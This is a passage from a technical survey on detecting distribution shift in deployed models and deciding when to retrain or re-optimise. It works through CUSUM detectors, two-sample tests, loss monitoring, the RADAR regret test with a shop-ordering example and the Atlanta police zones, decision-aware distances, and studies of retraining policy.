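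Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, measures each error against the agent's own recent errors. His detector takes the world model's prediction loss every 100 frames, standardises it by the mean and standard deviation of a trailing window of 100 values, and runs CUSUM with slack k = 0.5 and threshold h = 8. In three runs where he doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before it. The agent then discarded most of its old experience. Three runs are too few to show how often false alarms would occur over a long deployment.

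A moving baseline also absorbs slow changes in the world. If the shop's mean demand fell by 0.1 units a day, it would drop from 100 to 60 in 400 days. But each day's demand would be, on average, only about 5 units below the mean of the previous 100 days, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. With k at 0.5, the test would treat this as normal. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. Once the model has settled, a second test with a fixed baseline would detect such drift. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) found that the errors of a fully trained world model stay largely flat, so a simple threshold was enough.

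### Detectors for planners with frozen world models

A robot's world model predicts many numbers, and a detector has to reduce their residuals to a single score. A common choice is residual energy, the total squared error. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) compared residual energy with several alternatives for planners that work from camera images and whose world models are no longer being trained.

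The experiments used 254 shifts in how the robot carried out its commands, such as rotating every movement by up to 45 degrees or scaling it to between 0.5 and 1.25 times its intended size. The three simulated tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms and handling a cube. Besides residual energy, the comparison included a chi-squared test on the average residual, the loss and gradient size that model-adaptation methods compute, and detectors trained on labelled examples of shifts.

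Their own test uses the world model to work out what each kind of shift would look like. Let r be the residual, Σ its usual covariance, and J a matrix that gives the change in the predicted outcome for a small shift of each kind. The shift score is

s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

The score s keeps only the part of the residual that a shift could have produced, much like the score Nguyen and Huynh used to find damaged joints. The test sums s over a window of steps and compares the total with its normal variation.

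Residual energy discards the direction of the error, so a fault can look like an improvement. If a model normally predicts 2 too high and a fault raises the outcome by 1, the squared error falls from 4 to 1. A weak motor can also lower the residual energy, because a robot that moves less is easier to predict.

Li and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a window with a shift scores higher than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With windows of 20 steps, residual energy scored 0.44 to 0.60 on the weakest shifts. The shift score beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every test was close to perfect. The trained detectors were competitive only on the strongest shifts. Li and colleagues could also predict the shift score's AUROC to within 0.05, so an engineer can estimate beforehand which shifts a robot would miss.

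After an alarm, the system estimates the shift that best explains the recent residuals and replans with commands that cancel it. If the robot turns every movement 20 degrees to the left, the planner aims 20 degrees to the right. The world model stays the same. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Planner | Block pushing | Cube handling |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.873 | 0.520 |
| Shift, no correction | 0.650 | 0.378 |
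| Shift, best of five methods that adapt the model | 0.673 | 0.391 |
| Shift, correction after an alarm | 0.862 | 0.432 |
| Shift, true shift known from the first replanning | 0.864 | 0.440 |

The correction works almost as well as knowing the true shift. Much of the remaining loss on the cube task comes from limits on the commands. If a robot executes only half of each movement, the planner cannot compensate when it is already commanding the maximum. Waiting for the alarm before correcting also helped. Correcting from the start gained less than a point under shifts but lost 7.5 points on the cube task when nothing was wrong, because the system corrected for shifts that did not exist.

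On a real robot arm, the method found a 10-degree error in the base joint that the joint sensors did not detect. Correcting it reduced the typical reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3–5.5 mm.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The kinds of shift were known in advance, and the simulated correction pooled data from 50 episodes with the same fault. A single robot running episodes in sequence achieved 86% of the possible gain within sixteen episodes. Shifts smaller than the robot's ordinary variation between sessions go undetected, however much data one session provides. In the two-room task, the uncorrected planner succeeded in 75.2% of attempts under the shifts, compared with 76.0% without them, so even a perfect detector could have improved its decisions very little.

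## Testing whether a change matters to the decision

An alarm based on prediction errors shows that forecasts have become less accurate, but not that another plan would now do better. An alarm based on a model's inputs, which are available before the outcomes, does not show that either.

Suppose the shop starts to forecast demand from the weather. It expects a mean of 80 units on cold days and 120 on warm ones, and orders accordingly. In a mild winter, the share of warm days doubles. A test on the weather records would detect this, but the order for each kind of day would still be right. Then a competitor opens and takes 40 customers a day, whatever the weather. The shop now orders 40 units too many every morning, but the weather records look normal.

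### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test measures how far apart two sets of data are, and how often chance alone would separate them that much. For a single column of numbers, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes the share of old values and the share of new values at or below each point x, and finds the largest difference:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

If the shop's mean demand falls from 100 to 90, the old and new cumulative distributions differ most at 95. Demand is at or below 95 on about 40% of days before the fall and 60% of days after it, so D is about 0.2. With roughly 95 days in each sample, this difference is just significant at the 5% level.

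Most planning systems have many input columns. Analysts can test each column separately and divide the significance level by the number of columns, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate down but makes small changes harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in how columns vary together. For example, market days could start to fall mainly on warm days while the shares of market days and warm days both stay the same.

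The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity among old rows + average similarity among new rows − 2 · average similarity between old and new rows.

The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To judge significance, analysts shuffle the rows between the two sets many times and recompute the result each time.

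Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests with a classifier trained to tell old data from new. The classifier learns from half of each data set and is then tested on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. Its accuracy also has a precise meaning. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation

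TV(P, Q) = 2 · (a\* − ½),

where a\* is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on equal amounts of old and new data. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. A real classifier may be worse than the best one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance.

This distance is a poor guide to how much a change costs the shop. If mean demand falls from 100 to 90, the best classifier can tell old days from new with 60% accuracy. It also reaches 60% if demand becomes more erratic, as in the earlier example with mean 97.5 and standard deviation 30. The fall to 90 costs the shop about 9 a day in regret, but the more erratic demand costs it nothing.

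In practice, an input test can fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol and tested the input columns together with an artificial outcome column. The column-by-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm every time, even when no change had been added, because some columns held identifiers and the old and new samples had been drawn differently. A fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of the strong changes with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but it was unreliable when the changes affected less than 0.6% of rows.

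### From a detected shift to its effect

Rabanser and colleagues detected shift best by testing the outputs of an already trained classifier instead of the raw inputs. This test ignores input changes that do not affect the outputs, but it does not show whether the outputs are right. The researchers therefore suggest a spot check, in which someone correctly labels the examples that the classifier that separates old data from new most confidently identifies as new, then compares those labels with the model's predictions. The check needs few labels, but it may exaggerate the harm to typical cases because it covers the most unusual ones.

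The effect of a shift also depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. If the shop's recorded temperatures suddenly rise, the weather may be warmer, or the supplier of the data may have switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A heatwave may need no response, but a change of units would make every forecast wrong until someone fixed it. The method reproduces each suspected change on old data with known outcomes to estimate how well the model is performing now and how much a repair would help. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

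### Monitoring the loss

Once outcomes are available, an organisation can measure the harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed raising an alarm only when a model's expected loss has increased by more than a chosen tolerance ε. Their method has three steps:

1. From old data with known outcomes, compute an upper confidence bound U on the expected loss before the change.
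2. After each new outcome, compute a lower confidence bound L on the average expected loss since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so if the loss has not increased by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. Ordinary confidence bounds do not give this guarantee, because each is valid for a single look at the data, and recomputing one every day adds another chance of a false alarm each time. The method assumes independent observations and a loss that cannot exceed some fixed limit, but the distribution may keep changing.

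In one experiment, researchers tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits on distorted ones. People would probably find a shifted digit easier to read than a blurred one or one with a zigzag across it, but shifting was the only distortion that consistently raised the network's error rate beyond the tolerance. Looking at the images would have been a poor way to judge which change mattered.

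The shop can use lost profit as the loss in this method, since an order of 105 earns between −420 and 630 a day. But averaging over the whole monitoring period delays the alarm. Suppose mean demand falls to 60 after 300 normal days, and the tolerance is 50 a day. Daily profit drops by 344, but the average since monitoring began takes 52 days to drop by 50, even without any statistical uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses this kind of running average. To reduce the delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test every day and acting on the first alarm from any of them. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ, so guaranteeing an average of at least 1,000 days requires a δ of 0.001.

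### When loss and regret disagree

In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues objected that an increase in loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan to be out of date. The shop illustrates both points.

The more erratic demand cuts expected profit by 54 a day, so a loss monitor with a tolerance of 50 would eventually raise an alarm, even though 105 is still the best order. Suppose instead that a new bus stop brings more customers but makes demand less predictable, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 43. An order of 105 still earns 523 a day, because extra sales on busy days offset extra waste on quiet ones. The monitor would detect no loss, even though an order of 131 would earn 554.

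An organisation has to compare a plan with an alternative to decide whether to replace it. Loss monitoring is still useful for judging a forecast or classifier on its own, and a sudden loss is worth investigating even when no better plan exists.

### The RADAR test

Zheng and colleagues call their comparison RADAR (Regret-based Assessment of Decision Adequacy and Risk). It tests whether a deployed plan z₀ has an optimality gap above a tolerance τ under current conditions. The tester knows the form of the planner's objective f but not θ, the relative weights of its parts, such as cost and reliability.

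The first step infers θ from the plan itself, a technique called inverse optimisation. Presumably the planner chose z₀ because it was the best plan for the old conditions. RADAR therefore looks for the weights that make z₀ as close to optimal as possible on the old data:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises [average f(z₀, X, θ) − min over z of average f(z, X, θ)],

where X stands for the conditions on each occasion, such as a day's demand. An auditor who knew the shop's old demand and its order of 105 would notice that the order was the 60th percentile. From this the auditor could infer that being one unit short costs the shop 1.5 times as much as having one too many. With the selling price of 10, that ratio gives the two costs as 6 and 4.

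Next, RADAR splits the new data at random into two halves and uses one half to compute a challenger ẑ, the plan that would have been best on that half. On the other half, it calculates the average advantage of the challenger:

Δ̂ = average of [f(z₀, X, θ̂) − f(ẑ, X, θ̂)].

The split prevents the optimiser's curse, which would make a challenger chosen and scored on the same days look better than it is.

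The last step allows for chance. If the second half has m observations and the differences in loss have standard deviation σ̂, RADAR rejects the old plan when

√m · (Δ̂ − τ) / σ̂ > z₁₋α.

The threshold z₁₋α is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose the shop has 40 days of full demand data since mean demand fell to 60, and tolerates a regret of 20 a day. It uses the first 20 days to estimate a new order quantity, which comes to about 65. Over the other 20 days, ordering that quantity earns about 104 a day more than the current order of 105 units, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of about 96. The test statistic is √20 · (104 − 20)/96, or 3.9, so the shop should change its order.

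Small regrets take much longer to establish, so it is often easier to show that demand has changed than that the change is worth acting on. After demand falls to 90, the best order earns 9 a day more than an order of 105, and the standard deviation of the daily difference is about 43. Even with a tolerance of zero and a perfect challenger, the shop would need about 125 days of data for a 50% chance of rejecting the old order. The sensitive CUSUM would detect the fall in demand in about 29 days.

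### What the test assumes

RADAR's guarantees hold for large samples and require independent observations within each period, an objective that varies smoothly enough with the plan and the weights, and losses without extremely heavy tails. An imperfect challenger makes the test less sensitive but does not cause false alarms, because no challenger can be better than the true optimum.

The assumptions about the planner are harder to meet. If the shop's manager had ordered 105 out of habit, the inferred costs would be meaningless. The test also applies the old weights to the new conditions. If the supplier raised its price and nobody told the auditor, an order of 105 would still pass RADAR. And if the shop recorded only sales, its data could not show what a larger order would have earned.

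An auditor can't always learn enough about a planner's weights from its old plan. Suppose a planner can send a courier by a toll road, which costs 6 and takes 30 minutes, or a free road, which takes 50. It chooses the toll road, so its weight on time must be at least 0.30 a minute, but the auditor can't tell how much higher it is. Roadworks then slow the toll road. The table shows the regret from continuing to use it, with a tolerance of 1 per trip.

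| Delay on the toll road | Possible regret per trip | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 to 0.60 | Keep the route |
| 10 minutes | 0 to 3.00 | No answer possible |
| 20 minutes | 6.00 | Change the route |

With a delay of 10 minutes, the toll road is still the better choice for a firm that values time at 0.60 a minute or more. At 0.30 a minute, staying on the toll road costs 3 more per trip than switching. Both valuations fit the firm's original choice, so more travel-time data would not help the auditor tell which is right. The auditor would have to ask the firm how much it values time, or study its choices under other conditions.

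Zheng and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a problem with six possible decisions. The planner's choice was compatible with 40.6% of possible weights. When the chosen option became 25% more expensive, the possible regret ranged from 0 to 0.088, so it could be below or above the tolerance of 0.005. After an increase of 95%, it ranged from 0.084 to 0.335, so the planner should change the decision whatever its weights. The test can therefore fail to reject a bad plan because there are too few data or the weights are too uncertain.

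### Dividing shelf space

Zheng and colleagues compared RADAR with other tests on a simulated retailer that divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories. Each unit of demand was an image from Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small pictures of fashion items. At first, 60% of demand was for clothing, 25% for footwear and 15% for accessories.

In the harmless shift, shirts replaced T-shirts and ankle boots replaced sandals. The images looked different, but demand for each group stayed the same, so the best division of space did not change. One harmful shift moved demand towards equal shares for the three groups. Another changed the best division but hardly affected the loss from the old one, so loss monitoring would have little to detect.

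The table gives the percentage of 50 trials in which each test rejected the old plan. Each test had a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Shift and strength | RADAR | Mean of inputs | Distribution of inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, full | 6 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Harmful with steady loss, 90% | 68 | 14 | 66 | 4 |
| Harmful with steady loss, full | 74 | 18 | 80 | 6 |
| Towards equal shares, 20% | 26 | 6 | 78 | 76 |
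| Towards equal shares, full | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The test on the whole input distribution detected the full harmful shift with steady loss slightly more often than RADAR did. But it also rejected the plan in every trial of the full harmless shift, so the retailer could not tell from its alarms whether to move anything. Loss monitoring handled the harmless shift well but missed the harmful one that left the loss steady.

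RADAR was much less sensitive than loss monitoring to a weak shift towards equal shares. This may be partly because its tolerance was set to ignore any plan whose loss was within 10% of the best achievable. With only 50 trials, the figure of 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The trials were also easier for RADAR than an audit would be in practice, because the retailer's objective was known exactly apart from the weights.

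### Monitoring a plan over time

To monitor a plan continuously, RADAR estimates the weights once and repeats the other steps on a moving window of recent data. With N planned reviews, it divides the permitted false-alarm rate by N, which raises the threshold.

A harmless change remains harmless when a window contains data from both before and after it. A fixed plan's loss under a mixture of two regimes is the weighted average of its losses under each. No single plan can do better on the mixture than the average result of using the best plan for each regime. The fixed plan's regret under the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of its regrets under the two regimes, so if both are within the tolerance, its regret under the mixture is too.

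In a simulation with 200 observations per window, Zheng and colleagues first changed only the variance, which left the plan optimal, and later changed the mean, which made it suboptimal. An ordinary change detector raised an alarm after both changes, and each alarm faded once the change had passed out of the detector's windows. RADAR did not respond to the change in variance, but it kept rejecting the plan after the mean changed. This persistence helps a planner because the plan stays wrong until someone replaces it.

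### The Atlanta police zones

Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to a plan that a city had used for years. The Atlanta Police Department groups about 80 small areas, called beats, into six zones. Patrol cars usually stay within their zone, so the boundaries affect how officers share the work and how quickly they arrive. The department redrew the zones in 2011, and Atlanta's population grew by 15.8% between 2010 and 2017.

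The researchers assumed that planners wanted similar conditions in all zones. For each beat and week, they combined the average response time per incident with the average time an officer spent travelling and at the scene. They inferred the weight on each average from the 2011 plan and records from December 2008 to December 2010. They tested the plan at 38 quarterly reviews from December 2011 to March 2021, each using the previous 52 weeks of data. They set the tolerance at 20% and the permitted false-alarm rate over all reviews at 1%.

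The statistic stayed far below its threshold for nearly five years, then crossed it in June 2016 and stayed above it at later reviews. A standard test for changes in the average inputs raised an alarm at every review, so the department could not have used it to decide when to act.

The department replaced the plan on 17 March 2019, two years and nine months after the date of the RADAR alarm. *Data-Driven Optimization for Atlanta Police Zone Design* (Zhu, Wang and Xie, 2022) describes the redesign, which the researchers carried out with the department. They searched for plans that would even out total hours of work while changing no more than six beats, and the department chose one that moved four. The Atlanta Police Department's *Atlanta Police Make Changes To Four Zone Boundaries* (2019) gives the aim as roughly equal workloads and confirms that the previous realignment was in 2011.

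In the year after the change, the variance of workload between zones was 43.5% lower than in the year before. The average response time for high-priority calls fell by 5.8%, from 11.9 to 11.2 minutes, but for all calls it rose by 5.3%, from 29.7 to 31.3 minutes. These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed too. Zhu and colleagues found that call rates shifted after the redesign, and Georgia Tech reported at the time that the force was 400 officers short. The improvement in balance is large enough to suggest that a better plan existed in 2019, but it is weaker evidence about 2016.

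### What a retrospective alarm can prove

Zheng and colleagues call the June 2016 alarm an early warning, about a year before a measured deterioration, the 18% rise in workload variance that Zhu and colleagues report between 2016 and 2017. But Zhu and colleagues also describe the imbalance as already growing before 2017, and they cite an internal police proposal for redistricting dated 2016. The department may therefore have suspected a problem by the time of the alarm, in which case a faster decision would have mattered more than faster detection.

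The later evidence also uses a different measure of workload. Zhu and colleagues used total hours of work, which depend on the number of calls. RADAR used the average time per incident, so a zone could receive twice as many calls of the same length without changing that average. Extra calls would affect the test only indirectly, for example by making callers wait longer.

The challengers were not realistic plans either, because the researchers simplified the calculation by letting them split a beat between zones. This can overstate the regret of the existing plan, although the five years without an alarm suggest that the overstatement alone was not enough to cause one. The researchers also required every zone to keep its number of beats. The 2019 plan broke that rule, because Zone 2 lost two beats and Zone 6 gained two, so its success does not confirm that the challengers of 2016 would have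 worked.

The study shows that a regret test can raise alarms selectively on real records where a test on inputs raises them constantly. It covers only one city, and the researchers ran it after the outcome was known, so it does not establish how often such alarms would be right. It also does not compare RADAR with loss monitoring in Atlanta. Shixiang Zhu worked on both the redesign and RADAR, so an independent replication in another city would strengthen the evidence considerably. The strongest test would be to run the monitor live, with the objective and tolerance fixed in advance, and record what happened after each alarm.

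### Distances that measure regret

RADAR gives a yes-or-no answer about one plan. A decision-aware distance measures how far apart two distributions are by the loss the difference would cause. The simplest version is the regret from keeping the old distribution's best plan under the new distribution. For the shop, the distance from mean demand of 100 to 60 is 104 a day, and the distance from 60 to 100 is 136. The two differ, unlike most ordinary distances, because an order of 65 loses more when demand is high than an order of 105 does when demand is low. The distance from the original demand to the more erratic demand is zero.

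The calculation is harder when different people receive different decisions. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) considers an organisation that knows how its population has changed but not how each person has. Suppose a clinic gave treatment A to the 60% of patients who needed it and treatment B to the 40% who needed that. A year later, half the patients need each treatment, and each patient on the wrong one counts as a loss of 10. At best, only 10% of patients now need a different treatment, and keeping everyone on their old one gives an average loss of 1 per patient. If patients' new needs were unrelated to their old ones, half would be on the wrong treatment, for an average loss of 5. In the worst case, 90% would be on the wrong treatment, for an average loss of 9.

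Liu and Liu define their distance as the lowest of these costs:

D(old, new) = min over all ways of matching old to new of E[regret of keeping the old decision].

If D is above the tolerance, the organisation should update its decisions regardless of how individuals have changed. A low D is less conclusive, because the actual regret could be higher. Assuming that old and new needs are unrelated is not a safe alternative, because it would give the clinic a cost of 4.8 per patient even if every patient still needed the same treatment as before.

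For linear problems, the decision-aware distance also has a statistical advantage. The error bound for estimating it from n observations shrinks as n^(−1/2), however many numbers describe each person. The bound for the squared Wasserstein distance, a variant of the earth mover's distance, shrinks as n^(−2/d) when there are d numbers and d is above 4. With d = 20, halving the Wasserstein bound takes about 1,000 times as much data, while halving the decision-aware bound takes four times as much. The decision-aware bound shrinks faster because only the old decisions matter, not every detail of the people who received them, and there are usually far fewer distinct decisions than people.

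Liu and Liu also tested their approach on records tracking individual patients with Parkinson's disease, using a simplified treatment decision. The distance gave a lower bound on the actual regret, as intended. They then used the share of patients whose best decision had stayed the same to choose a more realistic matching between the old and new populations. The resulting estimates were closer to the actual regret than those from a Wasserstein matching or from treating the two populations as unrelated. A clinic could obtain that share by following up a sample of its patients.

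## Deciding when to retrain or re-optimise

A better plan may not be worth switching to, because switching costs money. Suppose changing the order quantity costs the shop 2,000, mostly for an analyst's time and a revised contract with the supplier. After mean demand falls to 60, the corrected order earns about 104 a day more than the old one, so the change pays for itself only if demand stays at that level for about another 20 days. If roadworks caused the fall and will end in a fortnight, the shop should leave its order alone. After a fall to 90, the gain is only 9 a day, and demand would have to stay at that level for more than seven months.

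The shop also can't be certain that demand has changed. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests retraining when

P(shift) > cost of retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model.

If regimes last 250 days on average, keeping the old order after a fall to 60 would cost about 26,000, so the threshold is about 8%. But this threshold is based on a choice between retraining now and never retraining, and the shop can also wait. Waiting one more day costs at most 104 and may avoid spending 2,000 on unnecessary retraining. If one more day of data were certain to settle the question, the shop should wait unless the probability of a fall was already above 95%. A single day of data is less conclusive than that, so the best threshold is between 8% and 95%.

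### Forecasting what retraining would gain

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extend this comparison to a whole sequence of decisions. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one unit of prediction loss, and N the number of predictions in each period. Over T periods, the total cost of a schedule with R retrainings is

eN · [α · R + p(i₁, 1) + … + p(i_T, T)], with α = c/(eN),

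where p(i, t) is the expected loss per prediction in period t from a model trained in period i, and i_t is the period of the latest retraining. The ratio α expresses the price of retraining in units of prediction loss. For example, suppose a bank checks 10,000 payments a week for fraud, each error costs 5, and retraining costs 20,000. Then α is 0.4, so retraining pays if it lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points for more than eight weeks.

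Regol and colleagues also limit how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If L is the largest difference, in any period, between the losses of models trained in consecutive periods, the best schedule contains at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. With T = 8 and L = 0.02, this allows three retrainings when α is 0.5 and none when α is 1. The limit is cautious. On one artificial dataset it ruled out retraining for α above 0.96, whereas the best schedule already contained no retraining at about 0.5. It is also of little use over long periods, because with T = 1,000 and α = 1 it would still allow 992 retrainings.

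To decide when to retrain, the method forecasts p(i, t) for models that have not been trained yet. It fits a small linear regression to the results of past models on later data, with the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the recent change in average inputs as predictors. Each forecast is a probability distribution, so the method can compare the 95th percentile of future cost with and without retraining and choose the option with the lower value. It updates the forecasts after every period.

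Regol and colleagues tested the method on five real and two artificial datasets, each with seven periods of history and eight periods of decisions. Its total cost, averaged over a range of values of α, was the lowest on six of the seven datasets. The method beat the next best by 5% to 18% on three of these six, but by less than 1% on the other three. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall.

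| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when ADWIN finds a change | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Forecast future performance | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The change detector retrained equally often at both prices because its calculation does not include the price. The forecasting method adjusted how often it retrained, but when retraining was cheap it still retrained less than half as often as it should have. A wrong value of α did little harm. On one dataset, only a large error in α raised the total cost by more than 1%.

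### Schedules and alarms

Most organisations use simpler rules, retraining either at fixed intervals or after an alarm. *When to Retrain*, published in August 2026, compares the two in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a classifier handles a stream of cases, and the relation between inputs and outcomes starts to change halfway through. The rule may retrain the classifier at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run. The old model stays in use until the new one has been trained and deployed, a delay of 11 to 520 cases in the main experiments.

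One policy retrains at evenly spaced intervals, another when the recent error rate passes a threshold, and a third when ADWIN detects a change in the errors. The table shows each policy's accuracy on artificial data after the change, using a model that does not update between retrainings. In the recurring scenario, two regimes alternate every 1,000 cases.

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
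|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN alarm | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule was clearly better under abrupt and gradual change. Alarms did better under recurring change, presumably because a fixed schedule coincides with the switches only by chance, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the experiment was repeated on network traffic and loan records, with the same patterns of change added, the schedule had the highest average accuracy on both. On the loan records, it led even under recurring change.

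The two alarms failed for opposite reasons. The error threshold was only slightly above the normal error rate, so noise kept triggering it. With the shortest delay in the main experiments, it used its entire allowance before the change. ADWIN was not sensitive enough. Under gradual change it used only 30% of its allowance, because the errors rose too smoothly for it to detect a clear break.

The fixed allowance probably exaggerates the advantage of a schedule. An organisation that pays for each retraining wastes money on false alarms but can still retrain after a later change. The study also measured accuracy without crediting a policy for retrainings it did not use, which favours a schedule that uses nearly all of its allowance.

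*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) penalises each retraining instead of capping the number. It compares six policies on 13 data streams, eight of them real, with outcomes arriving 800 cases late. The table gives the average rank of three of the policies, where 1 is best.

| Cost of one retraining | Fixed schedule | ADWIN alarm | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
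| 1 prediction error | 1.77 | 2.15 | 4.46 |
| 100 prediction errors | 2.92 | 2.69 | 3.77 |
| 200 prediction errors | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.54 |

When retraining cost almost nothing, retraining on a schedule and retraining on an alarm performed too similarly to separate statistically, and both were clearly better than never retraining. The schedule lost its lead as the cost rose, although the differences among the three policies at higher costs are too small to be reliable. On a stream of poker hands in which almost nothing changed, the schedule retrained uselessly 379 times. A schedule is therefore a sensible default when retraining costs little, but when it costs more, the policy has to take that cost into account.

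Sadeghian and colleagues also tested an alarm that accounts for the cost of retraining. It triggers retraining only if the estimated loss of accuracy per case, multiplied by the expected number of cases before the next alarm, is at least that cost. This is the same calculation as multiplying the shop's 104 a day by the expected length of the regime. When retraining is free, this alarm reduces to the ordinary one.

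A policy can also learn when to retrain. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained such a policy on flight-delay records and compared it with a schedule that updated the model about equally often. The learned policy scored higher on F1, which combines the share of delays a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. This is weak evidence, because the underlying classifier was hardly better than chance. Its F1 was 0.21, while predicting a delay for every flight would score about 0.30.

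### When retraining adds little

In *When to Retrain*, the choice of retraining policy made little difference when the model also made a small update after every case. Accuracy on the artificial data was then between 0.771 and 0.774 for all three policies and for no full retraining. None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically important difference, even when a new model took 2,050 cases to arrive. On the loan records, never fully retraining did slightly better than retraining on a schedule (0.715 against 0.702), because each full retraining used only a small set of recent cases and discarded what the model had learned from older ones.

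This result may not carry over to most planning systems. The classifier was linear, and it received the correct answer immediately after every prediction. Zillow had to wait months for its resale prices, and frequent small updates would not have shortened the wait. A large neural network may also respond differently to small updates than a linear model. If every new version needs approval, an organisation cannot update a model after each case.

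Retraining also adds little when the inputs change but the right predictions do not. In a fraud dataset of 590,000 card transactions, 190 of the 428 inputs shifted between the first half and the second. The shift did not consistently worsen the predictions of a model trained on the first half, so the study excluded the dataset from its main experiments. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, and this imbalance made the errors so erratic that ADWIN used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

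Retraining only when the inputs change can also miss changes that matter. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested this approach. On artificial, financial and web-traffic data, it worked almost as well as daily retraining, with far fewer retrainings. It did much worse on heart recordings, where the important change was in what the recordings looked like for a given diagnosis, and this didn't show clearly enough in the overall mix of recordings.

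The best evidence for retail demand comes from *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), which tested ten forecasting methods on daily Walmart sales and weekly online sales. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, with little loss of accuracy. Even going a year without retraining raised forecast error by less than 5%.

The best retraining interval depends on what the planner needs from the forecast. It was three to four weeks for the average level of daily Walmart sales, but about two weeks for percentiles. A shop that orders the 60th percentile of demand should therefore pay more attention to the two-week figure. Zanotti also warns that demand in both datasets was fairly stable, so the results show how rarely a retailer needs to retrain when demand is steady, but they don't show how long it can wait after a competitor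 opens.

### The delay before a new model takes effect

The shop's 20 days start when the new order takes effect. If detecting the fall to 60 takes five days and approving the new order takes ten, the new level must last about 34 days from the fall for the correction to pay for itself.

A delay can also block later retrainings. In *When to Retrain*, a new retraining could not begin until the previous model was in use. With a delay of 520 cases, a schedule that called for retraining every 500 cases skipped every second retraining and completed only about 10 of the 20 it was allowed. This lowered the schedule's accuracy by less than one percentage point under abrupt and gradual change, but by 4.9 points under recurring change.

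The same delay raised the accuracy of the error-threshold policy under abrupt change from 0.493 to 0.717. Further false alarms during a retraining had no effect, so the policy still had retrainings left when the real change came. A minimum interval between retrainings would give the same protection without keeping an old model in use longer.

Testing a new model adds to the delay. The full system of Sadeghian and colleagues retrains only after an alarm, a measured loss of accuracy and the arrival of enough outcomes. If an alarm comes but either of the other two is missing, it alerts staff and keeps the old model. A new model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, and the system returns to the old one if the new one does worse. In their main setting, a full cycle takes the following number of cases:

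| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Collecting enough outcomes after the change | 2,690 |
| Trial on a fifth of the cases | 2,300 |
| Trial on all cases | 1,400 |
| Total | 6,390 |

Each stage includes an 800-case wait for outcomes. If another change arrives within 6,390 cases, the system is still adapting to the previous one.

The extra caution had mixed results. On the streams where the researchers knew when the real change began, the system retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as the ADWIN alarm did, but its overall results were worse on most of those streams. When each retraining counted as no more than one prediction error, removing the trials improved the outcome on 11 of the 13 streams. When retraining counted for more, the full system beat the schedule, the alarm and never retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of weights. The trials are easier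 to justify where a bad model could do serious damage, which a count of prediction errors does not measure.

### Re-solving with fresh data

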